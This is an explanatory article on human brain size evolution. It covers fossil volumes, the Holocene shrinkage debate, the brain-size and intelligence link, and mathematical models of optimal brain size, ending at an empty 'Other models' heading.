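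His rates suggest that evolution could have enlarged the brain much faster than it did. He estimates that average brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, about the rate biologists measure in living animals. The long-term trend was only 0.00011 standard deviations per generation. If every change had been an increase, the brain's total growth of about 13 standard deviations would have taken fewer than 90 generations. Most changes must therefore have cancelled out, as they would if selection kept brains close to a best size that rose slowly. He extrapolated the short-term rate from fossils, though, and errors in measuring or dating them could have inflated it.

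### Dating the plateau

The most heavily used data on recent brain size come from the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and his colleagues. De Caro (2024), in *Human brains have shrunk*, grouped their skulls by age and added larger samples of recent people:

| Group | Age (years) | Mean volume (cc) | Number measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Neanderthals | more than 115,000 | 1,306 | 12 |
| Later Neanderthals | less than 115,000 | 1,459 | 14 |
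| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 to 23,400 | 1,477 | 62 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 23,400 to 11,700 | 1,444 | 74 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 11,700 to 5,000 | 1,446 | 43 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 5,000 to 100 | 1,389 | 72 |
| Recent people | about 100 | 1,341 | 10,363 |

The first three averages for *Homo sapiens* differ by at most 33 cc, which could easily be chance in samples this small. Another paper, also titled *Human brains have shrunk* (DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues, 2023), likewise found no trend among 136 skulls from 300,000 to 11,700 years ago, which average 1,458 cc. On this evidence, brains stopped growing at about the time our species appeared.

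Other researchers disagree. De Caro thinks the brains of *Homo sapiens* have been shrinking slowly from the start, but he bases this on a line fitted to only five averages. Püschel and colleagues found that our species' brains grew relative to body size, but their model pulls each species' trend towards the average for all species, which may have made *Homo sapiens* look more like its predecessors than it was. Scientific American's *Rambling Road to Humanity* describes a 1997 study that put the peak in brain size at about 75,000 years ago, at 1,440 grams compared with 1,300 today. Only 62 skulls cover the first 275,000 years or so of our species, too few to settle when its brains stopped growing.

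### How large were Neanderthal brains?

Later Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of *Homo sapiens* living at the time. Brain size ranged from 1,172 to 1,740 cc among the 25 adult Neanderthals listed by Tattersall and colleagues. Some had brains between 1,600 and 1,700 cc, and the largest came from Amud Cave in Israel. Tattersall and colleagues say later Neanderthals tended to have larger brains than earlier ones, but not consistently.

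Some early *Homo sapiens* had equally large brains. *Human Remains from the Pleistocene-Holocene Transition of Southwest China* gives 1,450 cc for a skull from Herto in Ethiopia and an average of 1,556 cc for skulls from Skhul and Qafzeh in Israel.

Neanderthals were heavily built, which may partly explain why their brains were larger than those of people today. VanSickle, Cofran and Hunt (2020), in *Did Neandertals have large brains?*, compared 11 Neanderthals with 94 recent people, using the width of the top of the thigh bone as a guide to body size. The Neanderthals' brains were in the range expected for larger people, and were significantly larger than the recent women's brains but not the recent men's.

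Neanderthal brain proportions don't seem to have been far outside the modern range either. In *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026) compared brain scans of two groups of living people, in the United States and China. In 9 of 13 brain regions, the difference between the two groups was larger than the difference other researchers had estimated between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* of their time.

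### Have brains shrunk?

*When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues, 2021) looked for changes in the trend of brain size across nearly 1,000 skulls, much as Weber did. The trend turned upwards 2.1 million years ago, as in Weber's data, became less steep 1.5 million years ago, and turned downwards only 3,000 years ago. The final slope implies that brains have since shrunk by about 11%.

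Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that 578 of the 987 skulls came from the last 100 years, while only 23 were between 5,000 and 1,000 years old. Those 23 came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China. When they averaged the skulls in 100-year steps, the downturn disappeared, and they concluded that brain size had been stable for 300,000 years.

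Their method could easily miss a real decline because it gives the 578 recent skulls the same weight as a single skull from 20,000 years ago. In their 2023 reply, DeSilva's team compared skulls from before 11,700 years ago with several large samples of recent people, and found a drop of 100 to 150 cc each time. The drop is too large to be chance, though the older skulls might not be typical of their time.

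More men's skulls than women's may have survived, which could bias the averages. De Caro left out one group of 25 skulls from Algeria after finding that 20 were probably men's. But this bias is unlikely to explain the whole drop. In Neolithic Europe, men's brains were 123 cc larger on average than women's, so a sample that was three-quarters male would average only about 31 cc more than a balanced one.

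A larger European series avoids the problem by treating men and women separately. Hawks (2011), in *Selection for smaller brains in Holocene human evolution*, gives these averages for men, mostly estimated from the outside of the skull:

| Period | Mean volume (cc) |
|---|---|
| Mesolithic (the last hunter-gatherers) | 1,567 |
| Neolithic (the first farmers) | 1,496 |
| Bronze and Iron Ages | 1,468 |
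| Roman period | 1,452 |
| Early Middle Ages | 1,449 |
| Late Middle Ages | 1,418 |
| Modern times | 1,391 |

Women's averages fell from 1,373 cc in the Neolithic to 1,210 cc in modern times. The timing of the men's decline depends largely on whether 35 Mesolithic skulls are included. With them, more than half of the decline came before or during the Bronze and Iron Ages, but without them, nearly three-quarters came afterwards. Estimating volume from the outside of a skull also requires a correction for bone thickness, and Hawks notes that a 5 mm difference in thickness can change the estimate by about 180 cc.

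Hawks found similar declines in China, Australia and southern Africa, but no steady trend in Nubian skulls from 3,400 to 600 years ago. Brains have probably shrunk in many parts of the world, but the evidence for a sudden change 3,000 years ago is weak. One mathematical model, in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025), also produces a decline, but a smaller and much earlier one.

### Why might brains have shrunk?

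Researchers have proposed several explanations, some of which could also account for the plateau:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Smaller bodies | Brains shrank at the same time as bodies, and by a matching amount |
| Warmer climate | Brains also shrank in earlier warm periods |
| Poorer diet | Brains shrank where people took up farming |
| Reliance on other people's knowledge | Brains shrank first in large societies with many specialists |
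| More efficient brains | Brains shrank without any loss of ability |

The palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer, in *Why Have Our Brains Started to Shrink?*, thinks smaller bodies explain some of the decline. Hawks calculates that they explain little of it. Among living people, brain size is only weakly related to weight, so a population that became 5 kg lighter should lose only about 22 cc. To lose 150 cc, people would have to become 34 kg lighter. Average height in Europe stayed about the same over the last 4,000 to 6,000 years, while brain volume fell by about 100 cc.

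This calculation depends on using the relationship between brain and body size within our species. Across mammal species, brain size rises roughly with body mass to the power of 0.75. By that rule, a body 10% lighter would have a brain 7 or 8% smaller, which would account for most of the decline. Hawks's choice seems better for a change within one species over a few thousand years. Stibel (2021), in *Decreases in Brain Size and Encephalization in Anatomically Modern Humans*, also compared skulls with bones from the same bodies and found that brains had shrunk relative to body size.

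Stibel favours climate as the cause of the decline in brain size. His *Climate Change Influences Brain Size in Humans* (2023) dates the start of the decline to about 15,000 years ago, as the last ice age was ending. Farming spread in the same warm period, so separating the two possible causes would require many more skulls from earlier warm periods.

Early farmers often ate too little protein and had unreliable harvests. Hawks suggests that this poor diet could have led selection to favour smaller brains, provided they worked as well as larger ones. DeSilva's team instead argues that people in large societies could rely on specialists and stored information, so each person could manage with a smaller brain. They compare this with ants, whose colonies solve problems that no single ant could. But an ant's brain is so unlike a human's that the comparison is only suggestive.

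Evidence from hunter-gatherers is a problem for both explanations. Hawks reports a drop of about 130 cc in Australia, where people did not live by farming or in cities. He also reports a drop of 100 to 150 cc among foragers in southern Africa, though only 12 skulls represent the earlier foragers. DeSilva's team also rejects smaller bodies, farming diets and self-domestication (selection against aggressive people) as explanations because all three began long before 3,000 years ago, but this argument works only if that date is right. *Shrunken Social Brains?* (2021) points out that if life in larger groups had made brains grow earlier in human evolution, the even larger groups of farming societies should have kept them growing.

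Greater efficiency is the hardest explanation to test, because a skull shows how big a brain was but not how well it worked. Cattle, pigs, horses and other domesticated animals also have smaller brains than their wild relatives, but a safer life could explain that as easily as greater efficiency could.

### Small brains that lasted

*Homo floresiensis* was one of the late hominins with australopith-sized brains. It was about a metre tall and made stone tools on the Indonesian island of Flores about 100,000 to 50,000 years ago. If it descended from *Homo erectus*, as some researchers think, brain size in its lineage fell by more than half. Others think its ancestors already had small brains.

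*Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa during the time of the Neanderthals. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* puts its brain at 465 to 610 cc. According to *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi*, the front of its brain was shaped more like ours than its small size suggests. *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene* (2025) argues that it behaved in ways researchers once thought required a large brain, but other archaeologists dispute the evidence.

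The survival of both species until so late suggests that more brain was not worth its costs for every hominin.

### What can the skulls settle?

Human bodies can support larger brains than today's average. Later Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens* had brains that averaged over 100 cc larger, and some Neanderthals' brains were 300 to 400 cc larger. Neanderthal mothers gave birth through birth canals similar in size to ours. Groups of hunter-gatherers fed these larger-brained children until they grew up. By Herculano-Houzel's figures, the extra 100 cc or so would have used about 40 kilocalories a day.

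The skulls don't show why larger averages didn't last. A plateau of up to 300,000 years doesn't mean that human brains had reached a permanent limit, because by Gingerich's dates an earlier plateau lasted about 800,000 years before brains began to grow again.

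## Are people with larger brains more intelligent?

People with larger brains are, on average, slightly more intelligent. Among living people, an extra 100 cc of brain volume is associated with about two or three more IQ points. Comparisons of siblings, and of people with different genes, suggest that at least part of this link is causal.

### How strong is the link?

Researchers usually describe the link between brain size and intelligence with a correlation, which is 0 when two measurements are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. Before brain scanners existed, they relied on head measurements and school results. According to *Beyond a bigger brain*, the statistician Karl Pearson concluded that head size accounted for only about 1% of the variation in education, and he thought it "absolutely idle" to predict anyone's ability from head size.

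The first study to use MRI scans, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 between brain size and intelligence in a group of 20 men. Larger studies have since found much weaker links. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples totalling 26,764 people and found a correlation of 0.24 in healthy people. The researchers also repeated the analysis in 432 ways, varying which samples they included and how they combined them. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and most were in the 0.20s.

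Two problems bias the estimate in opposite directions. Researchers are more likely to publish strong results than weak ones, which makes the average correlation too high. Methods that correct for unpublished studies lowered it to 0.20 or 0.21. But poor intelligence tests make any real link look weaker than it is. The correlation was 0.31 in samples given the best tests and 0.19 in samples given merely good ones.

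A large study with an analysis plan fixed in advance avoids the first problem. In *Are bigger brains smarter?*, Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018) analysed scans of 13,608 volunteers from UK Biobank. After adjusting for sex, age, height and ancestry, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and scores on a reasoning test.

The test was crude, with 13 questions and a two-minute limit. Nave and colleagues calculate that a perfectly reliable test might have given a correlation of up to 0.32. That is probably too high, because they divided the measured correlation, 0.19, by the test's reliability, about 0.60. The standard correction divides by the square root of the reliability, which gives about 0.25.

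*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* used a longer set of tests on volunteers from the same project. An earlier study by the same researchers, using only the short test, had found a correlation of 0.177 between brain size and test scores. With better testing, the correlation rose to 0.276, according to the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*.

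### Points per 100 cc

IQ tests are scaled so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. If the link is a straight line, then:

extra IQ points per 100 cc = correlation × 15 × 100 ÷ standard deviation of brain volume in cc

Nave's results imply a standard deviation of about 140 cc. The table uses that figure throughout:

| Estimate | Correlation | IQ points per 100 cc |
|---|---|---|
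| Pietschnig and colleagues, lowest | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Nave and colleagues | 0.19 | 2.0 |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, healthy people | 0.24 | 2.6 |
| UK Biobank, longer set of tests | 0.276 | 3.0 |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, highest | 0.37 | 4.0 |

The calculation assumes that brain volume varies as much in every sample as it did in Nave's. In a group whose brain volumes varied less, such as a group of women, the same correlation would mean more points per 100 cc. The calculation also describes only differences between existing people. If brain size caused the whole difference and the relationship stayed linear, a brain 10% larger than average (135 cc more) would add about three points.

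Brain volume is a poor guide to any one person's intelligence. A correlation of 0.24 means that volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in intelligence test scores. The larger-brained of two people chosen at random would have the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Beyond a bigger brain* reports that volume and other measures of brain structure together account for about 20% of the variation.

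### Why the correlation could mislead

Brain size could correlate with test scores without affecting them. A child who eats well and is rarely ill may grow a larger brain and also do better at school. Parents with more education may give their children both better health and better teaching. Causation might even run the other way, because learning changes the brain.

The rule can fail badly when people use it to compare groups, such as men and women. In one American sample, men had 155 cc more space inside the skull than women. At 2.0 to 2.6 points per 100 cc, men should score three or four points higher on average. But *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports little or no difference in average intelligence between the sexes, and suggests that other features of the brain make up for the difference in size. Within each sex, people with larger brains do tend to score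 higher, and Pietschnig's team found the link equally strong in healthy men and healthy women (0.26).

Family income is harder to rule out as an explanation. *Patterns of brain-wide associations reflect socioeconomics* (Marek, 2026) compared scans of 9- and 10-year-olds with 649 facts about their lives and abilities. Brain patterns were most strongly linked to the wealth and opportunities of a child's neighbourhood, and the patterns linked to IQ closely matched those linked to wealth. After an adjustment for social background, about 70% of the links between brain and IQ were no longer statistically significant, according to WashU's *Socioeconomic factors linked to lasting imprint in kids’ brains*. Among children from well-off backgrounds, there was no link between brain and IQ.

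The scans in that study measured the thickness of the cortex and how activity in different regions rises and falls together, so the result doesn't directly concern brain volume. Among the adults in Nave's study, the correlation was still 0.19 after accounting for birthplace and neighbourhood poverty. But the poverty measure describes where they live as adults, which may be very different from where they grew up.

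### Siblings and genes

Comparing siblings removes many of these doubts, because brothers and sisters usually share their parents, home and neighbourhood. Early sibling studies, each with fewer than 100 people, found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) used much larger samples. Among 1,022 people with brain scans, the correlation between brain size and intelligence within families was 0.18. Among 2,698 people in Minnesota, the correlation between head circumference and intelligence within families was 0.19. Both figures are corrected for measurement error, so they should be compared with the higher estimates for the general population. The correlation seems to be weaker within families, but most of it remains.

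The sibling results also rule out an explanation based on how people choose partners. If intelligent people tended to marry people with large heads, their children would inherit genes for both traits, and the traits would be correlated even if neither affected the other. But a child receives one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so a child who got more genes for a large brain than a sibling would be no more likely to get the separate genes for intelligence.

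Siblings can still differ in other ways, for example if one was seriously ill as a baby. Lee and Morris (2025) describe a genetic test that addresses some of the remaining explanations. If a larger brain raises intelligence, any gene variant that enlarges the brain should also raise IQ. A variant that raises IQ need not enlarge the brain, because it could act in some other way, such as by changing how connections between neurons adjust.

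The results fit this pattern. All 24 of the variants with the clearest effects on brain volume affected IQ in the same direction. If the two traits were unrelated, the probability of this happening by chance would be about 1 in 17 million. Of the 243 variants with the clearest effects on IQ, only 151 (62%) affected brain volume in the same direction. Lee and colleagues had found a similar imbalance between genes for head size and genes for years of education.

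Other genetic studies also find that the traits overlap, but their estimates differ. Lee's team found a genetic correlation of 0.41 between head size and education. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, found one of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence, using brain data from 47,316 people, compared with about 10,000 for Lee's team. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* found that gene variants for a larger head in infancy went with better scores later. It found no such evidence for variants that make a newborn heavier or longer, so general growth before birth is unlikely to be the explanation.

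The 24-out-of-24 result is less decisive than it looks, because the pattern weakens when larger studies add more variants. Lee and Morris suspect that volume is a proxy for something else, which may be the number of neurons in certain regions. If so, the link would still be useful for thinking about evolution, since extra neurons usually need extra space, but adding tissue would help only if it were the right kind.

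Gray matter seems to be more closely linked to intelligence than the rest of the brain is. When Nave and colleagues analyzed the parts of the brain separately, the link with reasoning scores was about twice as strong for gray matter as for white matter.

### Brains grew in the twentieth century

Americans born in the 1970s have larger heads inside than those born in the 1930s. DeCarli, Maillard and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes of Framingham Heart Study Participants*, compared scans of 3,226 people from families in one Massachusetts town. The volumes below are adjusted for age and sex, and leave out the lower part of the skull that holds the cerebellum:

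| Measure | Born in the 1930s | Born in the 1970s |
|---|---|---|
| Space inside the skull (cc) | 1,234 | 1,321 |
| White matter (cc) | 442 | 476 |
| Gray matter of the cortex (cc) | 493 | 504 |

The space inside the skull grew by 87 cc, or about 7%. (The paper gives 6.6%, which is the increase as a share of the later figure.) Greater height explains little of this, since adjusting for height still left a difference of 77 cc.

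The older group were about 70 when scanned and the younger group about 46. This age gap is a problem for measurements of brain tissue, which shrinks with age, but the skull doesn't shrink in the same way. DeCarli's team also compared 1,145 people scanned between the ages of 55 and 65, and those born in the 1950s had 21 cc more space inside their skulls than those born in the 1940s.

Forty years is too short for natural selection to have caused this change. DeCarli and colleagues attribute it to better conditions early in life, including health and education, but they did not test that explanation or measure childhood diet. Their volunteers were also mostly white, healthy and well educated.

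If better food was one of the causes, a poor diet had kept some children born in the 1930s from growing brains as large as their genes allowed. This limit on individual growth is weak evidence about evolution, because hunter-gatherers may have been better or worse fed than Massachusetts children in the Depression. Natural selection could also still favour genes for a larger brain where food holds back children's growth, if the benefits were great enough.

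Brains appear to have shrunk by 100 to 150 cc since the last ice age. The Framingham families gained more than half that much in 40 years with almost no genetic change, so some of the differences between skulls of different periods may reflect how well people lived rather than how they had evolved.

The gain in brain size probably raised test scores only slightly. At 2.0 to 2.6 points per 100 cc, another 87 cc would correspond to about two IQ points, while scores rose by two or three points per decade for much of the century. Even two points may be an overestimate, because gray matter, which has the strongest link with reasoning, grew by only about 2%, and that increase was not statistically significant.

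### Do the largest brains still bring a gain?

If larger brains brought diminishing returns within the human range, intelligence would rise steeply with brain size among people with small brains and level off among people with large ones. Nave and colleagues report that the link seems weaker, or even absent, at both extremes. Diminishing returns would explain this only at the upper extreme.

There are more ordinary explanations. Only about 300 of 13,608 people would have brains more than two standard deviations above the average, which is too few to measure a weak link well. A 13-question test also can't separate very able people from one another. And a quality check removed the 366 scans that looked least like the others, which may have included some of the most unusual brains. So we can't tell from these data whether there is a flat top.

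The link between brain size and intelligence fails in some medical conditions. Certain developmental disorders produce an abnormally large brain (megalencephaly), often along with intellectual disability. The correlation between brain size and test scores can also be weaker in people with autism, which is more common than usual among people with very large heads. In a 2015 study by Lefebvre and colleagues, which Pietschnig's team included, the correlation was 0.23 among 366 people without autism but only 0.04 among 328 people with it. Yankowitz and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap in one pair of groups, with correlations of 0.38 without autism and 0.05 with it, but a much smaller gap in another pair, with 0.35 and 0.25.

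In these cases the brain is large because its growth went wrong, so they don't show that a larger brain would have been useless if it had evolved gradually, with many genes changing together and selection removing the combinations that worked badly.

### From test scores to surviving children

Lee and colleagues think their results justify considering the hypothesis that human brains grew because natural selection favoured intelligence. That explanation requires brain size to have a causal effect on test scores, but selection also depends on how many surviving children people have, which none of these studies measured. The guppies bred for larger brains learned better but had fewer young.

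An IQ test taken indoors by well-fed adults is also an odd measure of what a forager needed to know. An extra 100 cc of brain goes with only two or three more IQ points, but it could have made a larger or smaller difference to tracking an animal or remembering where to find water in a dry year. Nobody has measured how it would have affected the number of children who survived.

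## Where does brain growth stop in mathematical models?

In simple models, brains stop growing at the size where a little more brain tissue would use as many resources as it brings in. Brains therefore grow larger when their tissue needs fewer resources, even if each addition helps less than the last. A detailed model of human brain evolution responds to changes in these needs in much the same way, though its results depend on several values that researchers chose to match the data.

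### The simplest model

Suppose that a brain of size x adds b ln(x) to the number of surviving children and subtracts c x from it. The number b describes how useful brain tissue is, and c is the reduction caused by each unit of tissue. The benefit has diminishing returns because the natural logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount each time x doubles.

net benefit = b ln(x) − c x

One more unit of brain adds b/x to the benefit and c to the cost. Growth is worthwhile as long as b/x is greater than c, and it stops when they are equal:

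b/x = c, so x = b/c

If b is 2,700 and c is 2, in arbitrary units, the best size is 1,350 cc, the human average. If c, the burden of each extra cubic centimetre, halves to 1, the best size doubles to 2,700 cc. Returns still diminish, since an extra cubic centimetre adds 2 units of benefit at 1,350 cc and only 1 at 2,700 cc, but 1 unit is now enough to offset the burden.

Growth stops in this model only because there are both costs and diminishing returns, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two stopped it. With no costs, a larger brain would always be better, however small the gain. If returns did not diminish, every extra cubic centimetre would add the same benefit, and growth would either never start or never stop.

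A lower cost enlarges the brain less when the benefit of each extra cubic centimetre falls more steeply. If that benefit fell with the square of brain size, halving the cost would enlarge the brain by 41% instead of 100%. If it fell with the fifth power, the increase would be 15%.

*A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search* similarly proposes that vertebrate brains vary so much in size because the balance between the energy a brain uses and the cognitive benefits it provides differs between species.

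### Adding a hard maximum

Now suppose that no brain can exceed 1,500 cc, whatever its benefits:

| Cost of each cc | Best size with no maximum (cc) | Best size with a maximum of 1,500 cc |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 675 | 675 |
| 2 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| 1 | 2,700 | 1,500 |
| 0.5 | 5,400 | 1,500 |

The maximum has no effect while the best size is below it. Once the cost of tissue falls below 1.8, the brain stays at the maximum of 1,500 cc, and neither lowering the cost further nor making the tissue more useful would change its size.

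Only a hard maximum like this is strictly a ceiling. A limit set by the point where the drawbacks of a larger brain outweigh its benefits moves whenever either changes. Most proposed limits on human brains seem to be of this movable kind, since food supplies, birth canals and childcare have all changed during human evolution. The wiring estimates come closer to a hard maximum, because if a brain more than twice the present size really would process less information, no amount of extra food would make it worth having.

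### A model of the body's energy budget

The simple model doesn't explain where the benefit comes from. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to derive it from the energy an animal gains by being skilled. Their model follows a population of females from birth to menopause and divides each body into three parts:

- the brain
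- reproductive tissue, defined narrowly as ovarian follicles that are nearly ready to release an egg
- everything else

Each part uses energy for upkeep, and whatever is left goes to growth:

energy for growth = success at getting food × energy a body of that size could burn at rest − upkeep of all three parts

Brain tissue uses about 9.9 watts per kilogram, while the rest of the body uses only about 0.9. A larger body can take in and burn more energy, so growing, early in life, tissue that needs little energy can help support a brain later.

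Genes determine what share of the growth energy each part receives at each age. The brain spends half its energy on learning and remembering skills for getting food. More skill brings in more energy, which can go into growing the brain, the body or the follicles. The number of offspring is proportional to the mass of follicles. A computer then searches for the growth pattern that leaves at least as many offspring as any mutant's would.

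How much energy a given level of skill brings in depends on the challenges an individual faces. The model has four kinds:

| Challenge | Who takes part | Share in the best fit for *Homo sapiens* |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological | One individual against nature | 60% |
| Cooperative | Two partners against nature | 30% |
| Competition between individuals | One individual against another | 0% |
| Competition between groups | Two partners against two others | 10% |

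González-Forero and Gardner tried combinations of these shares in steps of 10 percentage points to find the one that produced the most human-like adults. That combination gave a brain of 1.28 kg, compared with 1.31 kg for an average woman.

Ecological challenges made brains larger in the model, while cooperation made them smaller, because an individual could rely on a partner's skill instead of growing a brain that uses a lot of energy. Competition between individuals produced either smaller brains, or large brains on bodies that were too small. Two equally skilled rivals each win half the time, so neither gets more food when both become more skilled. With enough competition, growing a large brain was no longer worthwhile, and females put their energy into early reproduction instead.

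This contradicts the popular idea that people evolved large brains mainly to outwit each other. But the 60/30/10 split was fitted to the data, not predicted. Because the four shares must add up to 100%, the researchers could adjust three numbers to match only two, adult brain mass and adult body mass, so a close match is not very surprising. Still, the model can't match everything. With the other settings unchanged, it fitted *Homo naledi*, *Homo floresiensis* and *Australopithecus afarensis* at least ten times less closely than the best-fitted *Homo* species.

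### Returns to learning

Human-sized brains and bodies also required a particular relationship between skill and food. In an ecological challenge, and leaving out help from the mother:

success at getting food = competence ÷ (competence + difficulty)

Competence rises with skill, which the model measures in terabytes of information. González-Forero and Gardner used two curves for this. In both of them returns diminish, but at different rates. With their settings, the formula gives these rates of success:

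| Skill gained since birth (terabytes) | Success, strongly diminishing returns | Success, weakly diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 47% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 82% | 74% |
| 3 | 87% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 91% |

When returns diminish strongly, the first terabyte adds about 23 percentage points and the fourth adds only 3. When they diminish weakly, the first adds 15 and the fourth still adds more than 6, so it remains worthwhile to keep learning and to grow the brain that learning requires.

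*A model for brain life history evolution* describes an earlier version of the model with only ecological challenges. In that version, adult brains reached 1.02 kg with strongly diminishing returns and 1.53 kg with weakly diminishing returns. The two cases also used different costs for learning and memory, so the difference in returns may not account for the whole gap. But weakly diminishing returns also gave larger brains across the other settings the researchers tried.

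González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have kept the returns from falling so fast. A child who has to discover everything alone soon runs out of easy improvements, but the accumulated knowledge of earlier generations always leaves something useful to learn. In the model, the switch to weakly diminishing returns comes between *Homo erectus* and *Homo heidelbergensis*, a larger-brained species that was present by about 600,000 years ago. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* points out that complex stone tools, control of fire and woodworking also appeared or became established around then. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because nobody in the model learns from a wider culture. Instead, the researchers change how quickly returns diminish and interpret that change as culture.

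### When brain tissue costs more

González-Forero and Gardner also varied the energy needed to maintain the brain, using only ecological challenges. With weakly diminishing returns, the results were close to those of the simple rule x = b/c:

| Brain upkeep (watts per kg) | Adult brain in the model (kg) | Size expected from x = b/c (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 1.54 | 1.54 (starting point) |
| 10.8 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
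| 11.7 | 1.28 | 1.29 |

With strongly diminishing returns, raising the energy needed to maintain brain tissue by 10% reduced brain mass by 11%, from 1.03 to 0.91 kg. In this range, the model has no hard maximum, and tissue that needs less energy gives a larger brain. The comparison covers a change in energy needs of only about a fifth, so it doesn't show that halving them would double brain mass.

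The same test shows how uncertain the fitted percentages are. Published estimates of the energy needed for the brain's upkeep differ enough to change the predicted brain mass by up to 250 grams, while the difference between Neanderthal and *Homo sapiens* brains that the model is meant to explain is only about 130 grams.

The energy needed for memory has the opposite effect. *A model for brain life history evolution* reports that brains became larger when each skill took more energy to remember, because an individual then needed more brain to hold the same amount of skill. Brains were largest when the environment was moderately hard and skills were moderately effective. If food is easy to get, a small brain is enough. If food is too hard to get, or if remembering skills takes too much energy, the individual can't learn enough to support a large body and does better by reproducing early.

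### Much more brain, slightly more skill

Adults in the model stop gaining skill when remembering what they know uses up all the energy the brain has for skills. At that point:

skill × memory cost = share of brain energy used for skills × upkeep per kg × brain mass

Adult skill is therefore proportional to brain mass divided by the cost of memory. For *Homo sapiens*, with half of the brain's energy going to skills, an upkeep of 313 megajoules per kilogram a year and a memory cost of 50 megajoules per terabyte a year, this gives:

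0.5 × 313 × 1.28 ÷ 50 = 4.0 terabytes

In the model in a preprint of *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, Neanderthals have brains 45% larger than those of *Homo erectus* (1.41 kg compared with 0.97 kg) but only 7% more skill (4.40 terabytes compared with 4.11). If a given amount of memory took the same energy to maintain in both species, the larger brain would hold 45% more skill.

This is because the modellers gave Neanderthals a memory cost of 50, 39% higher than the 36 they gave *Homo erectus*, which cancels out most of the advantage of the Neanderthals' larger brains. The preprint suggests that later hominins may have learned more complex skills, so that the quality of skills changed more than the quantity. That is possible, but no fossil or experiment shows that the memory cost rose. The modellers adjusted these costs by hand so that predicted growth would roughly match human growth.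 The 7% is therefore weak evidence that larger brains brought hominins little extra ability.

### Brains as a by-product of fertility

The 2018 model calculated only the endpoint of evolution. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, extended it to trace the path to that endpoint, starting from hominins the size of australopiths. He concludes that human brains expanded because brain size was genetically correlated with the number of ovarian follicles later in life, rather than through direct selection for brain size.

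Direct selection is the effect of a trait on survival and reproduction when every other trait stays the same. Everyone in the model has the same chance of dying, however clever they are, and the number of offspring depends only on follicles. So a mutation that enlarged the brain and changed nothing else would not affect the number of offspring.

But when a mutation directs more energy to a child's brain, she learns more, gets more food as she grows up and so has the energy for more follicles. Natural selection favours the mutation because of the extra follicles, and the larger brain spreads with it. Similarly, a grower who saves seed only from the plants with the most fruit may end up with plants that have larger leaves, because leaves make the sugar that goes into fruit.

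Although brains are a by-product in the model, they still matter because they bring in food. The finding follows from the assumption that only follicles affect the number of offspring, and *Why did the human brain size evolve?* describes it as "perhaps trivial in hindsight". If skill also helped people to avoid predators or survive accidents, there would be direct selection for it. The paper cites genetic evidence that fits the by-product account, such as genes linked to skull shape that are especially active in the female reproductive system. But genes often have several functions, so this doesn't show that brains grew because of selection on fertility.

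In the model, total selection, which includes a trait's indirect effects, usually favours a larger brain when brains are the size of *Homo habilis*'s. By the time brains reach the size of ours, it is usually slightly negative, so a slightly smaller brain would be associated with more offspring.

Yet the brain doesn't shrink to that better size, because genes in the model control how growth energy is divided at each age and can't change brain size separately from everything else. Evolution stops when no available change in this division would increase the number of offspring, even if that leaves the brain a little too large. In the simple model, the brain can take any size, so evolution stops at the best one.

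### Where the model fails

González-Forero and Aida Gómez-Robles compared the model with fossils and living people in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*. It matched adult brain and body sizes in six species of *Homo* and much of the timing of human childhood and adolescence. They also list several failures:

| In the model | In fossils or living people |
|---|---|
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals reach their final brain size within about 1.1 million years of starting at *Homo habilis* size | Both took much longer |
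| Asian *Homo erectus* brains rise quickly from 700 to 1,000 grams | The rise was slower |
| *Homo habilis* brains swing between 400 and almost 1,000 grams | Known skulls range from about 500 to 800 cc |
| Children's brains grow in spurts, with one just before adolescence | Average growth curves are smooth, though individual children's may not be |
| Early hominins get most of their food by cooperating | Cooperative feeding varies a lot among chimpanzees |

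The researchers attribute the wild swings to the start of each run, when the model suddenly changes the conditions that australopith-like animals live in. Real conditions probably changed more gradually. The timing is also uncertain because the model counts evolutionary steps rather than years. The researchers assumed that each step takes 11,500 years, but they have not checked this against data.

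The larger difficulty is that the researchers have so far tested only one model, although their method is supposed to compare several and keep the one that explains the evidence best. In a commentary on the 2018 study, the anthropologist Richard McElreath welcomed the approach because ordinary statistical comparisons are hard to interpret when brain and body growth affect each other (McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*). He also thought the work was neither perfect nor complete, according to Discover's *Why Are Our Brains So Big, Anyway?*.

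### Other models

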